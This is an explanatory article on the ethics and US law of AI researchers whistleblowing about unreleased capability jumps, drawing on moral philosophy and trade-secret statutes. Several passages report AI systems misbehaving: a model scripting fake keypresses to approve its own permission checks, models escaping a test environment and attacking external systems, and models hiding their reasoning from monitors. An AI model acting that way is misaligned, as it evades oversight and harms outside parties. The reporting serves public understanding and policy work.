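# Whistleblowing about secret AI capability jumps: the legal and ethical options for researchers

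## The situation a researcher faces

Employees of AI companies may consider whistleblowing when they know, and the public does not, that a model still in training or testing can do far more than the one before it and that its safety measures have not kept up. Such a large, undisclosed gain is called a capability jump. It appears first at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their researchers promise in writing to keep company information confidential, and the company may treat a test result as a trade secret. American, European and British law protects some people who disclose such information, depending on what they report and to whom, but it does not settle whether a researcher ought to do so.

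### How a capability jump comes to light

A company can learn how strong a model is before training ends, because engineers save copies, called snapshots, along the way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in April of that year, describes in unusual detail how these snapshots are tested. Staff run evaluations on several of them to see whether the model can, for example, exploit software flaws or help plan work with a dangerous virus. They also test a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because refusals hide what a model can do. A steep rise in scores between snapshots, or a large lead over the old model on the same tests, is the first sign of a jump.

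The signs appeared early enough in Mythos Preview that Anthropic held it back from general use by its own staff for a 24-hour review, the first time it had done so with any model. Only a small group had access during the review. Specialists in alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend), interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen quick checks, and research leaders reviewed the resulting recommendation. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic published its results six weeks later, on 7 April.

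OpenAI moved faster with a model called Astra. After a few days of internal tests, the company concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September and, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released the model on 3 September. In both cases the company itself told the public. A researcher faces a dilemma when the company stays silent or when its announcement leaves out the worst test results.

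The tests are also becoming less able to measure capability gains. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company's admission that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. The size of the jump therefore depends on the measure. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, put at about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the company's strongest named model at the time. Two employees who had each seen only one of these results could disagree in good faith about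 whether there had been a jump.

In the first days after a capability jump, only the people who run the tests and the leaders who read the results know about it. Later, many colleagues may notice that the new model is stronger because they work with it. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Model 2 "heavily" for coding and generating data. But colleagues can notice that a model writes better code without knowing how it did on a weapons test or which of its activities nobody monitors. The fewer people know these details, the easier it is for an employer to guess who disclosed them.

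### Why a model can do harm before its release

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. It carries risk even though no customer can use the model, because the model writes and runs code on the company's own systems. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the danger as a model using that access to tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

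Some of this has happened on a small scale. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all with early versions. In one case that its monitoring picked up, the model tried to start a second AI agent without the usual permission checks and was blocked. It then started the agent with the checks in place and wrote a script that imitated a human keypress to approve each request. The 24-hour review had missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only in use. Anthropic said the new model looked safer than its predecessor on tests of its inclinations, and that the added risk came from its greater ability and the new uses people found for it. This matters for anyone weighing a capability jump because a model that misbehaves less often can still do more damage.

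The damage can also spread outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). One of the models with a key role was unreleased, and OpenAI had not publicly named it when Fortune (2026) reported that the company had deactivated it. Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, according to SiliconANGLE. The company discovered the attacks only in a later review, which, according to thezvi, found 141,006 occasions on which a model had unintended internet access.

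OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability. It had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. Staff who worked on those runs could presumably see that gap, but the public had no way to.

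### What a safety framework promises

A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The idea is to choose the safeguards before the developer has a valuable new model and is under pressure to use it.

Under OpenAI's rule for hacking, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. When Astra came close to this level, the company paused any internal work with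 it that did not meet stricter security rules.

Anthropic's policy relies more on publication. The company must issue regular risk reports covering all its models, and if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must explain how the new model changes the risk assessment. As Anthropic summarised it in April 2026, the second duty applies only when a model is released, so the company need not report on a model it keeps for internal use until the next regular report, which is where Model 2 was disclosed.

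Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, and companies can change the policies they write. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a new version that replaced its numbered safety levels with thresholds. OpenAI said in August, days after Astra had approached the top threshold, that it would revise its framework too. thezvi expects developers to alter a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, but also to act with caution when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from general release, which its policy did not require, gives some support to the second expectation. It is therefore hard for a researcher to judge a company's conduct by its framework, because the company can comply while the danger grows or depart from the text for defensible reasons.

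### The Axios account of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. The sources said that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a cover story for the people monitoring it. Some insiders think the problem has a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future models for internal use only. Several employees said executives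 had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. In the replies Axios printed, neither company denied that the stronger models exist.

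That is a large number of sources, and parts of what they said fit the public record. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in August that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as Axios reported. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years. But Mills published no test data, so a reader cannot tell how many of the sources had run a test or read its results, which models failed, or what safeguards were in place when they did. The phrase "far more powerful" also seems at odds with Anthropic's August description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5, though that description covered events only to mid-July and the companies may well have trained something stronger since. A regulator could learn from the account that many insiders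 were afraid, but not where to investigate.

### What counts as whistleblowing

Whistleblowing occurs when a current or former member of an organisation reports serious wrongdoing or danger there to someone who may be able to act on it, such as a senior manager, a board, a public authority or, in some circumstances, the press. The legal meaning is narrower than this ordinary one, because statutes protect only certain people and certain reports. A report that qualifies is called a protected disclosure, and the employer may not punish the person who made it.

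Leaking is the unauthorised release of confidential material for any purpose, often by someone who stays anonymous. A single act can be both a leak and whistleblowing. Whether any of the people who spoke to Axios was legally a whistleblower depends on what that person revealed and the law where they work. Resigning in protest differs from both because it doesn't require disclosing anything. Axios listed four senior people with safety, ethics or forecasting roles who had left OpenAI by August 2026, but didn't give their reasons. A researcher who argues in a planning meeting that the tests were too thin is expressing ordinary dissent, which is part of her job. She comes closer to whistleblowing when she tells someone with the power to intervene that her managers are ignoring or hiding a danger.

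*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, includes whistleblower protection among the key ways to make AI companies more transparent. It lists pre-release testing among the subjects outsiders know too little about.

### The bind

The researcher faces three difficulties. The first is that the company's dangerous conduct may be legal, so the researcher may have no crime to report to the police. No general law in the United States requires a company to tell the public what an unreleased model can do, and training a model whose capabilities exceed what its safeguards can handle is not in itself a crime.

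The evidence is secret. Test scores, transcripts and training records belong to the company, and contract and trade-secret law restrict what an employee may do with them. An employee who includes them in a warning may be sued, but a warning is easy to dismiss without them, as the Axios account shows. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Katyal, treats corporate secrecy as a central obstacle to holding makers of algorithms to account. One of her examples is Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles, after which federal inquiries followed. She calls him one of the first, and few, technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking nondisclosure agreements.

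A researcher who knows about a capability jump also depends on the company financially. Frontier developers pay staff partly in shares, so a dismissed researcher can lose more than a salary. The value of those shares has recently become more concrete because Anthropic has gone public and, as Axios reported in August, OpenAI was preparing to do the same. An employee with unsold shares has a personal stake in the company's reputation just when a safety disclosure would damage it most.

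Companies have legitimate reasons to keep test results to themselves. A rival that learns what a new model can do, and how its developers achieved it, saves time and money. Details of security controls help anyone who wants to steal the model. Some results are also dangerous in themselves. While testing Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI found that the model had discovered and used two previously unknown, unpatched flaws in V8, a widely used piece of browser software. A researcher who published those test logs to prove that the model was dangerous would have given criminals a working attack.

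The researcher's decisions come in a rough order. The researcher first has to judge whether the concern is serious and well founded enough to report, then find out what the employment contract and trade-secret law forbid and whether the company has broken any law. Legal advice and decisions about evidence come next, before any report. The researcher then chooses where to take the concern, usually starting with a manager or an internal channel, then a public authority in the country whose law applies, and last the press, the public or a resignation. The law does not require this order everywhere, and an urgent danger can change it. Its advantage is that a researcher who has complained to a manager can still go to a regulator, and documents that cannot be withdrawn once published go to the press only after other options have been considered.

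## Judging whether the concern justifies a report

A researcher who has seen a capability jump must first decide whether the danger is serious enough, and the evidence good enough, to report it to anyone. Philosophers have argued about this decision since around 1980, mostly in relation to engineers and government officials. Some justify whistleblowing by the harm it prevents, others by the reporter's part in a wrong or by the duties of her job. The choice between these accounts matters for a capability jump because the harm has usually not happened yet and the evidence belongs to the company.

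### Preventing harm

The American business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test in the early 1980s, in an article about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and burn when another vehicle hit it from behind. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, gives the test in De George's own words. An engineer may go public with safety information when:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
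2. she has made her concern known to her superiors; and
3. having got no satisfaction from them, she has exhausted the company's internal channels, including the board of directors.

She has a duty to go public only when two further conditions also hold:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

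An engineer who has complained in vain about a grave danger but lacks proof may therefore speak out, but has no duty to. The standard for a duty is high partly because whistleblowers risk serious harm to themselves. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether whistleblowing might even go beyond the call of duty, given that employers demote and fire whistleblowers and some whistleblowers go to prison.

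De George wrote about harm that a product *will* do. A fire was unlikely for any one Pinto driver, but with so many cars on the road, some fires were nearly certain. A company that trains a powerful model with weak safeguards is taking one large risk, or a few, and may well avoid a disaster. De George's wording doesn't settle whether a 2% chance of a disaster counts as "serious and considerable" harm. It seems to if the disaster is large enough, since we wouldn't want an engineer at a nuclear plant to wait to report a danger until a meltdown was more likely than not.

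Exhausting internal channels may take too long. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before internal use took 24 hours, while a board may not meet for weeks. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a looser version of the test, in which the engineer may cut the internal steps short if completing them would put other people or herself at too much risk. This version also requires evidence that she has "or has accessible". That helps an AI researcher, who may be able to tell an investigator which records to request without copying any of them. American whistleblower statutes often require only a reasonable belief, even if it turns out to be wrong.

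The last condition, strong evidence that publicity will work, is the hardest to meet. A newspaper story about a model's test scores might lead the company to pause, or it might change nothing while a rival trains a similar model. If a duty to report requires such evidence, hardly any researcher who sees a capability jump will have that duty. Santa Clara University, in a teaching case on engineering ethics, calls this sort of requirement very conservative. If a catastrophic meltdown were nearly certain, an engineer ought to risk her job for even a chance of preventing it. This correction is sensible, but it covers only near-certain catastrophes, and a researcher can seldom show that a new model will cause one.

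### Taking part in a wrong

Michael Davis, another American philosopher, thought that De George's test did not fit the people everyone regards as whistleblowers. One of his examples was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Boisjoly's famous testimony to the presidential commission came after the shuttle had broken apart and its crew had died, too late to prevent the harm he had feared. Davis also observed that whistleblowers seldom stop the harm they report and often suffer badly for trying, whereas De George's reasoning suggests a duty to help when help will work and doesn't require too much sacrifice. Davis granted that De George had offered sufficient conditions for justified whistleblowing, which could withstand a few exceptions, but he thought there were too many.

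Some evidence supports Davis about the harm whistleblowers suffer. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found retaliation in 57–67% of the cases. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, which De George's test would not normally allow. But the sample contains only well-known people whose reports succeeded, and it doesn't show that those who skipped the internal steps were right to do so. Defenders of De George say that Davis misread both the test and the cases. They could add that an honest record of why Challenger failed might save the crew of a later flight.

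Davis based his own theory on complicity. Jing (2024) explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that, on this theory, taking part in wrongdoing is itself wrong, whatever the consequences, and an employee ought to disclose her organisation's wrongdoing if that is how she can avoid complicity. In Davis's full statement, the duty applies to an employee who is a voluntary member of a legitimate organisation and learned what she knows through her work there. She must believe that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. Her beliefs must be justified and true. She can fulfil the duty by telling a suitable representative of the public, so a report to a regulator could be enough.

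The two theories give different answers when a company misleads people. Suppose it announces that a model passed its safety tests, but the researcher who ran them knows the tests could not have detected the danger. Her work now supports a false statement. Davis would say she must correct it even if nobody is likely to stop the model. De George would say she may go public after trying the internal channels, but has no duty to do so without strong evidence that publicity would prevent harm. Suppose instead that a programmer on an unrelated product sees the same results by accident. She has contributed little or nothing to the deception, so Davis's theory gives her no clear duty. De George's theory could give her one if she had proof and a way to prevent the harm.

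Davis's theory is harder to apply to a company that is open about the risk and takes it anyway, because the theory requires serious moral wrongdoing and not just danger. Reasonable people may disagree about whether it is wrong to train a model whose safeguards are lagging when the leaders have read every test result and a rival is close behind. The theory also requires the researcher's belief that it is wrong to be true as well as justified, and she may have no way to know whether it is true.

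Complicity can also be defined more widely. According to *Silence as complicity and action as silence*, a person who knows that a colleague is harassing students is morally complicit if he fails to report it, even though he took no part. On that view, the programmer can't dismiss the matter as another team's business. The view fits the known cases better in one respect, because Beri and Baker classed only 20–33% of the whistleblowers in their sample as complicit in the wrongdoing. Its weakness is that it extends the duty to report to everyone who hears of a problem, including people who understand it poorly.

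### Loyalty and the duties of a job

In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility*, the philosopher Sissela Bok (1980) describes a choice between public and private good, and finds three elements in whistleblowing: dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation. Each brings its own obligations. A dissenter has to get the facts right and ask how serious the matter is. Because she is breaching loyalty to her colleagues, she should try the alternatives inside the organisation and go outside only as a last resort. And because an accusation can ruin an innocent person, she owes the accused fairness, which for Bok includes examining her own motives and being wary of anonymous charges.

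Ronald Duska rejected the part about loyalty. In Oxford University Press's textbook summary, he argues that a company is not the kind of thing anyone can owe loyalty to, so whistleblowing involves no real moral conflict. Duska is probably right that a researcher owes no devotion to a corporation. But she still has obligations to it because of the promises she made, and to colleagues who spoke frankly in front of her because they expected her to keep what they said to herself.

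A report about a capability jump need not include Bok's third element, accusation. A researcher can describe only the hazard, for example by writing, "The hacking tests no longer register improvement, and the model goes into internal use on Monday." That statement requires less proof than a claim that a particular executive hid the results, and it does less harm if it is mistaken. An investigator may need to know who ignored the warning, but the researcher can supply that later.

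The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola disagree with the idea, common to De George and Bok, that whistleblowing is an exceptional act. *Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) contrasts the view of it as a last resort of individual conscience with a view of it as an ordinary duty, part of how an organisation's members answer to one another. As Jing reports the argument, the roles in an organisation depend on each other, so one person's misconduct threatens the working of the whole, and the others have a duty to expose it so that the organisation can correct itself. *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within* (Bocchiola and Ceva) places the duty within an "ethics of office" and holds that an institution's members should be the first to oversee it.

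This describes a safety researcher's position rather well. A company employs her to find out what a model can do and to say so. If her manager removes an alarming result from a report, she needn't calculate the chance of a catastrophe before objecting, because her job was to make sure the people deciding about the model knew the result. The threshold for speaking is lower than De George's, and the duty starts on her first day instead of after every other step has failed. But the duty is mainly to make the organisation work, so it supports a report to a manager, a safety committee or the board much more clearly than a call to a journalist.

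Jing objects that the theory suits organisations that are already transparent, where misconduct is a one-off, but fits badly with those that are secretive by design. Frontier developers are somewhere in between, since they publish risk reports but also keep a great deal secret, partly for good reasons. Santoro makes two other objections in *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, which discusses related work by Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti. He thinks disclosure should stay a last resort, and he points out that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to resist a bad practice, so they shouldn't bear equal responsibility for it. For example, a junior evaluator who has raised her concern with her team leader in writing has done more of what she could than a research director who read the same message and said nothing.

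### The case for keeping the secret

Professional codes recognise both a duty to warn and a duty to keep confidences. Under the code of ethics that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted in 2018, computing professionals should report signs of risks that might cause harm, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do not act. The code also warns that careless reporting can itself cause harm. It permits disclosure of confidential information that is evidence of a breach of the law, the organisation's rules or the code, but only to appropriate authorities. A researcher who can show that her company has departed from its safety framework may therefore have a better case under the ACM code than one who thinks the framework itself is too weak. Members of IEEE, the large engineering association, promise to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public or the environment.

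The ethics board of the American engineers' society NSPE has considered an engineer's complaint about defence spending that didn't involve safety. It treated whistleblowing in such a case as a matter of personal conscience, and warned that the engineer might well lose his job over it. None of these codes gives a whistleblower legal protection, and many AI researchers belong to no professional society. But the codes are some evidence of what experienced practitioners think is reasonable, and the ACM code in particular leans towards telling an authority rather than the public.

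Candid safety testing depends on confidentiality. Staff who test whether a model can help make a biological weapon have to write down what it got right, and they can do that candidly only if they trust their colleagues to keep the file confidential. A researcher who breaks that trust, even for a good reason, may leave the company less safe. Managers may show the next alarming result to five people instead of fifty, and may leave out members of the safety team. This harm is speculative, and a company that responded that way would share the blame, but the researcher should take it into account.

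She may also be wrong about the danger because she sees only part of the company's defences. Someone who runs hacking tests may not know that the security team has cut the model off from the internet, or that the company has already briefed a government agency. In at least 90% of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. But an AI researcher whose company divides sensitive information among small groups may know one test score and have to guess at the rest of the facts.

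Spreading true information can also be dangerous, a risk that philosophers call an information hazard. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public from debating an important policy. They accepted that this might help other countries build the weapon.

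Merely revealing that an AI capability is possible may help rivals and attackers a great deal. A rival that learns that a model can break into well-defended systems without human help knows that the same investment is likely to succeed, and an attacker knows what to look for in the next public release. How much harm this does depends on how close others already are and on whether the company was about to announce the result anyway. A warning can describe the general result and leave out the dangerous details, a distinction that companies also make. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that Microsoft promises to publish information about its models' capabilities while taking care to minimise information hazards and protect commercially sensitive material.

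A comparison with state secrets strengthens the researcher's position somewhat. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) regards the unauthorised disclosure of classified information as "political vigilantism", because the whistleblower crosses boundaries that the state has drawn around its secrets. She thinks it can still be right if the whistleblower keeps it within suitable limits and reveals something the public ought to know and deliberate about. A company's secrets don't have a government's authority behind them, so one of the reasons against disclosure is weaker. The requirement of suitable limits applies just as much, because a stolen exploit works equally well whether a government or a company wrote it.

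### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues also identify a danger that arises even if everyone involved is well informed and means well. Suppose that publishing a set of test results would do more harm than good. Twenty people could publish them, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging that publication is right. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With five people it would be about 23%, and with a hundred more than 99%.

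This is the unilateralist's curse. It arises because a single person can publish, so the outcome depends on whoever is most in favour, not on the average opinion. In the general model, each of N people estimates the value of an action whose true value, V, is negative. Each estimate is V plus a random error, and p is the chance that the error is large enough to make the action look good. The chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, that chance is about one half with four people.

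The 64% figure depends on the twenty evaluators judging independently. Colleagues who read the same test report and talk over lunch will tend to make the same mistakes. If all twenty always judged alike, the chance of a wrongful disclosure would be 5%, the same as for one person. The real figure for a group of evaluators is probably between 5% and 64%.

A researcher will also want to know how likely she is to be mistaken. Suppose that disclosure is right in half of all such situations, and that each person who sees the evidence has a 50% chance of favouring disclosure when it is right and a 5% chance when it is wrong. A researcher who favours disclosure, and doesn't know what others think, is then wrong about one time in eleven. If three colleagues have studied the same evidence and independently decided against disclosure, her chance of being wrong rises to about 41%. If nineteen have, she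 is almost certainly wrong. This inference fails if the colleagues never saw the evidence or kept quiet out of fear.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation become less willing to act alone. They can follow it by pooling their information. If they can't do that, each can set a higher bar for acting, on the assumption that she is the most enthusiastic person in the group. In a version of the model where the value of the action is uncertain, with the same spread as the errors, someone deciding alone would act on any estimate above zero, but the best bar is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. People can also "comply in action, defy in thought" by keeping their own opinions but letting an existing institution or a majority vote decide.

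Following the principle would have silenced some people whom many now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most of the officials with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the case, but suggest that the vote might include outsiders and that people may remember successful defiance better than failed defiance. A vote among a frontier developer's staff would raise another problem, because many of the voters own shares in the company. In the model, everyone is trying to serve the common good, but employees who stand to lose money from a disclosure may not be.

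*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, goes further and argues that people already face so much pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the risk of lawsuits or lost promotions, that a rule against acting alone would mostly prevent good actions. It makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it says the dangers are widely agreed on. The argument is reasonable for dissent in general, but less reassuring when it comes to disclosing a file that contains a working cyberattack.

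The argument also applies to the companies. If several developers can each decide to train a more dangerous model, the one most optimistic about its safeguards will go first. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks institutions usually limit the curse. For example, the long drug approval process catches a researcher's overoptimism about a new molecule. He finds the curse most serious for new technologies that carry a small risk of extreme disaster and have little regulation, such as future AI. He also wants large technology companies to consider the curse before they release something that governments could not easily undo. A company that tells a worried researcher to trust the group's judgement is asking everyone outside to rely on a single developer.

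### Confidential reports and shared silence

Most of the arguments against acting alone are arguments against publication. A confidential report to a competent authority reaches few people, and the authority can ask the company for facts that the researcher couldn't see. In the example with twenty people, suppose that each mistaken judgement now leads to a report instead of a publication, and that the authority has an independent 90% chance of recognising each mistaken report. Each person's chance of causing a wrongful intervention falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance that at least one of the twenty causes one falls from 64% to about 10%. Even then, the result may be an unnecessary inspection that the authority can call off, whereas published information can't be taken back.

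Such a report can leave out most of what makes a leak dangerous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries might check each other's compliance, suggests that the parties agree in advance on what a protected whistleblower may pass on. This would include a high-level description of the possible violation and information that lets an inspector investigate further, but not digital copies of models, data or code, unless they are shared through technology that preserves confidentiality. Bommasani and colleagues similarly expect a clear reporting process to help hold companies to account while limiting the disclosure of trade secrets and the misuse of information. The advantage depends on the authority that receives the report. An authority with no technical staff will miss errors that a good one would catch, and one with poor security may lose the file to the attackers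 the researcher was worried about.

A whole group can also make the mistake of staying silent. If twenty people each independently had a 50% chance of reporting a real danger, the chance of all of them staying silent would be about one in a million. In practice, people watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) models a group whose members want approval and must decide whether to keep questioning a procedure that still seems to work. Colleagues may mistake the questions for opposition, so members stop asking, and over time fewer of them can judge the procedure for themselves. This can happen without anyone being hostile or organising the silence.

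Shared responsibility can also discourage colleagues from supporting a whistleblower. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how colleagues in Britain's National Health Service decide whether to support someone who reports a wrong that outsiders can't easily verify. In the model, once colleagues are sufficiently implicated themselves, none of them supports her, even if she has stronger job protection. The more power managers have over careers, the less implicated colleagues need to be before they withhold support. The model still needs testing against real hospitals. But a team that has signed off a series of safety tests together, and whose members own shares in the company, looks much like the group it describes, so the team's silence is very weak evidence that a researcher is wrong.

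Speaking up doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen either. *Leaks, Legislation and Freedom of Speech* quotes a description of the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, as a disaster that "alert whistleblowing" could have averted. Yet it also reports that workers and a journalist had raised concerns, which the local authority ignored.

### What a researcher can establish before reporting

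The moral theories leave room for disagreement, but much of the uncertainty is about facts that a researcher can check. In *A justification of whistleblowing*, the philosophers Manohar Kumar and Daniele Santoro require a disclosure to be informative, truthful, supported by evidence and intended to prevent harm. A researcher who can say precisely what she knows is much better placed to meet those conditions than one who reports that the new model is frightening.

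The researcher can begin by checking what was measured. A score means little without the version of the model, the tools it had and the number of attempts it was allowed. It also matters whether the tested version had its normal safeguards or was a "helpful-only" version that no user would have access to. The older and newer models have to be tested under the same conditions, because new tools can raise either model's score, and an ordinary improvement can look like a jump if only the newer model had them.

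Other explanations for the result are worth checking carefully. The test questions may have leaked into the training data, the grading program may have a fault, or the model may have found a way to cheat on the test. A colleague who is entitled to see the results can repeat the run, which also gives the researcher a second opinion without any disclosure. If the score falls back to normal, there may be nothing to report. If the result holds on a different test of the same ability, chance and leaked questions are much less likely to explain it.

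The researcher should describe the missing safeguard as specifically as the capability. "Security is inadequate" is easy to deny, but another person can confirm or refute that "nobody monitors what the model does during these training runs". If she can do so within her normal work, she should find out whether the safeguard is absent, untested or just something she can't see from her position. The person responsible for it may have a good explanation.

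The need for a report and what it could achieve depend partly on who already knows. If the head of security and the board have the full results, the disagreement is about how to judge them, and another internal memo may add little. If a manager has kept the results from them, telling them could solve the problem quickly. The researcher should be careful about assuming that colleagues who seem relaxed know the full results, since some may have seen only a summary.

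How much checking the researcher can do depends on how soon the model could cause harm. If it will stay in a sealed test environment for a month, she has time to repeat the tests and raise the matter with her manager. She may not have that time if the model will get access to the company's own code tomorrow morning, and asking for an unnecessary day's delay would do far less harm than wrongly doing nothing. She should be able to describe a plausible way the harm could happen and roughly when, even if both are uncertain.

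The last question is who could act on the concern while learning the fewest secrets. A manager with access to the test results doesn't need to be told any new ones. A regulator may need only a description of the danger and the names of the records to request. A journalist usually needs documents or other sources to confirm the story, and readers then learn whatever the journalist decides to print.

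## What trade-secret law and employment contracts forbid

American law treats a researcher's disclosure of the same test results differently depending on whether she gives them to her manager, a regulator or a journalist. Trade-secret law protects valuable information whether or not she has signed anything. Her contract usually covers much more, including facts that would be of no use to a rival. Both have exceptions for people who report wrongdoing, but most apply only when somebody may have broken a law.

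### What counts as a trade secret

The main federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which gave companies a general right to sue over stolen trade secrets in federal court. The Act's definition of a trade secret, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers almost any financial, scientific or technical information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have independent economic value because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

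Facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states. A researcher who takes no documents can therefore still reveal a trade secret by talking.

A trade secret's value has to come from what somebody else could gain by learning or using it. Before 2016 the definition referred to information that "the public" did not know, but Congress replaced "the public" with people who could obtain economic value from the information. What a researcher might disclose about a capability jump therefore doesn't obviously qualify if it would only embarrass the company.

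Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and unpublished training methods are trade secrets if the company guards them. A rival with the weights could run the model without paying to train it, and one that knew the methods could skip many failed experiments.

A benchmark score from an unannounced model is probably also a trade secret, though this would be harder for a company to prove. A rival could use the score to judge how far behind it was and how much to spend on catching up. That value may not last long. Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview six weeks after internal use began, after which the published scores were no longer secret. A score on an obscure internal test might also mean little to anyone outside the company.

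It is harder to say whether the fact that a model has crossed a danger threshold is a trade secret. That fact reveals no method, and a company that was about to announce it would struggle to show that a few hours' secrecy was worth much. OpenAI, for example, made its announcement about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion. But knowing that a capability is achievable can help a rival, so a court would need evidence about how close rivals were to achieving it themselves.

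A company's trade-secret claim is weakest when the information is that a safeguard doesn't exist, because a competitor gains little from learning, for example, that nobody monitors certain training runs. In *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters*, the law firm Houston Harbaugh comments that passwords and access keys generally count as measures that protect a secret, not as trade secrets themselves. This applies only by analogy, since the comment concerns controls that exist. The company's claim gets stronger as the researcher adds detail, because a precise description of a security gap could help a thief steal the model's weights. Disclosing that nobody monitors certain runs is therefore much safer than disclosing the address of an unprotected server.

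According to IP Update, the Ninth Circuit has held that a company claiming a trade secret must show that others could not readily have found the information out. The company must also identify the secret "with sufficient particularity". Thompson Hine (2026), another law firm, reports that the Fourth Circuit requires this identification in the complaint, while the Ninth lets the company wait until the parties begin exchanging evidence. These rules help a researcher who gave only a general warning, because the company must point to something specific that she revealed, but she will already be paying for a defence by then.

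### What the owner can do about a disclosure

Under the Act, a person misappropriates a trade secret if she acquires it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or espionage, or if she discloses or uses it without consent, knowing that she learned it under a duty to keep it secret. An evaluator who runs a test as part of her job has acquired the result properly. But if the result is a trade secret, she misappropriates it by giving it to a reporter, even if she earns nothing and doesn't want to hurt the company. Telling a manager who is allowed to see the result is not misappropriation, because the company consents to that.

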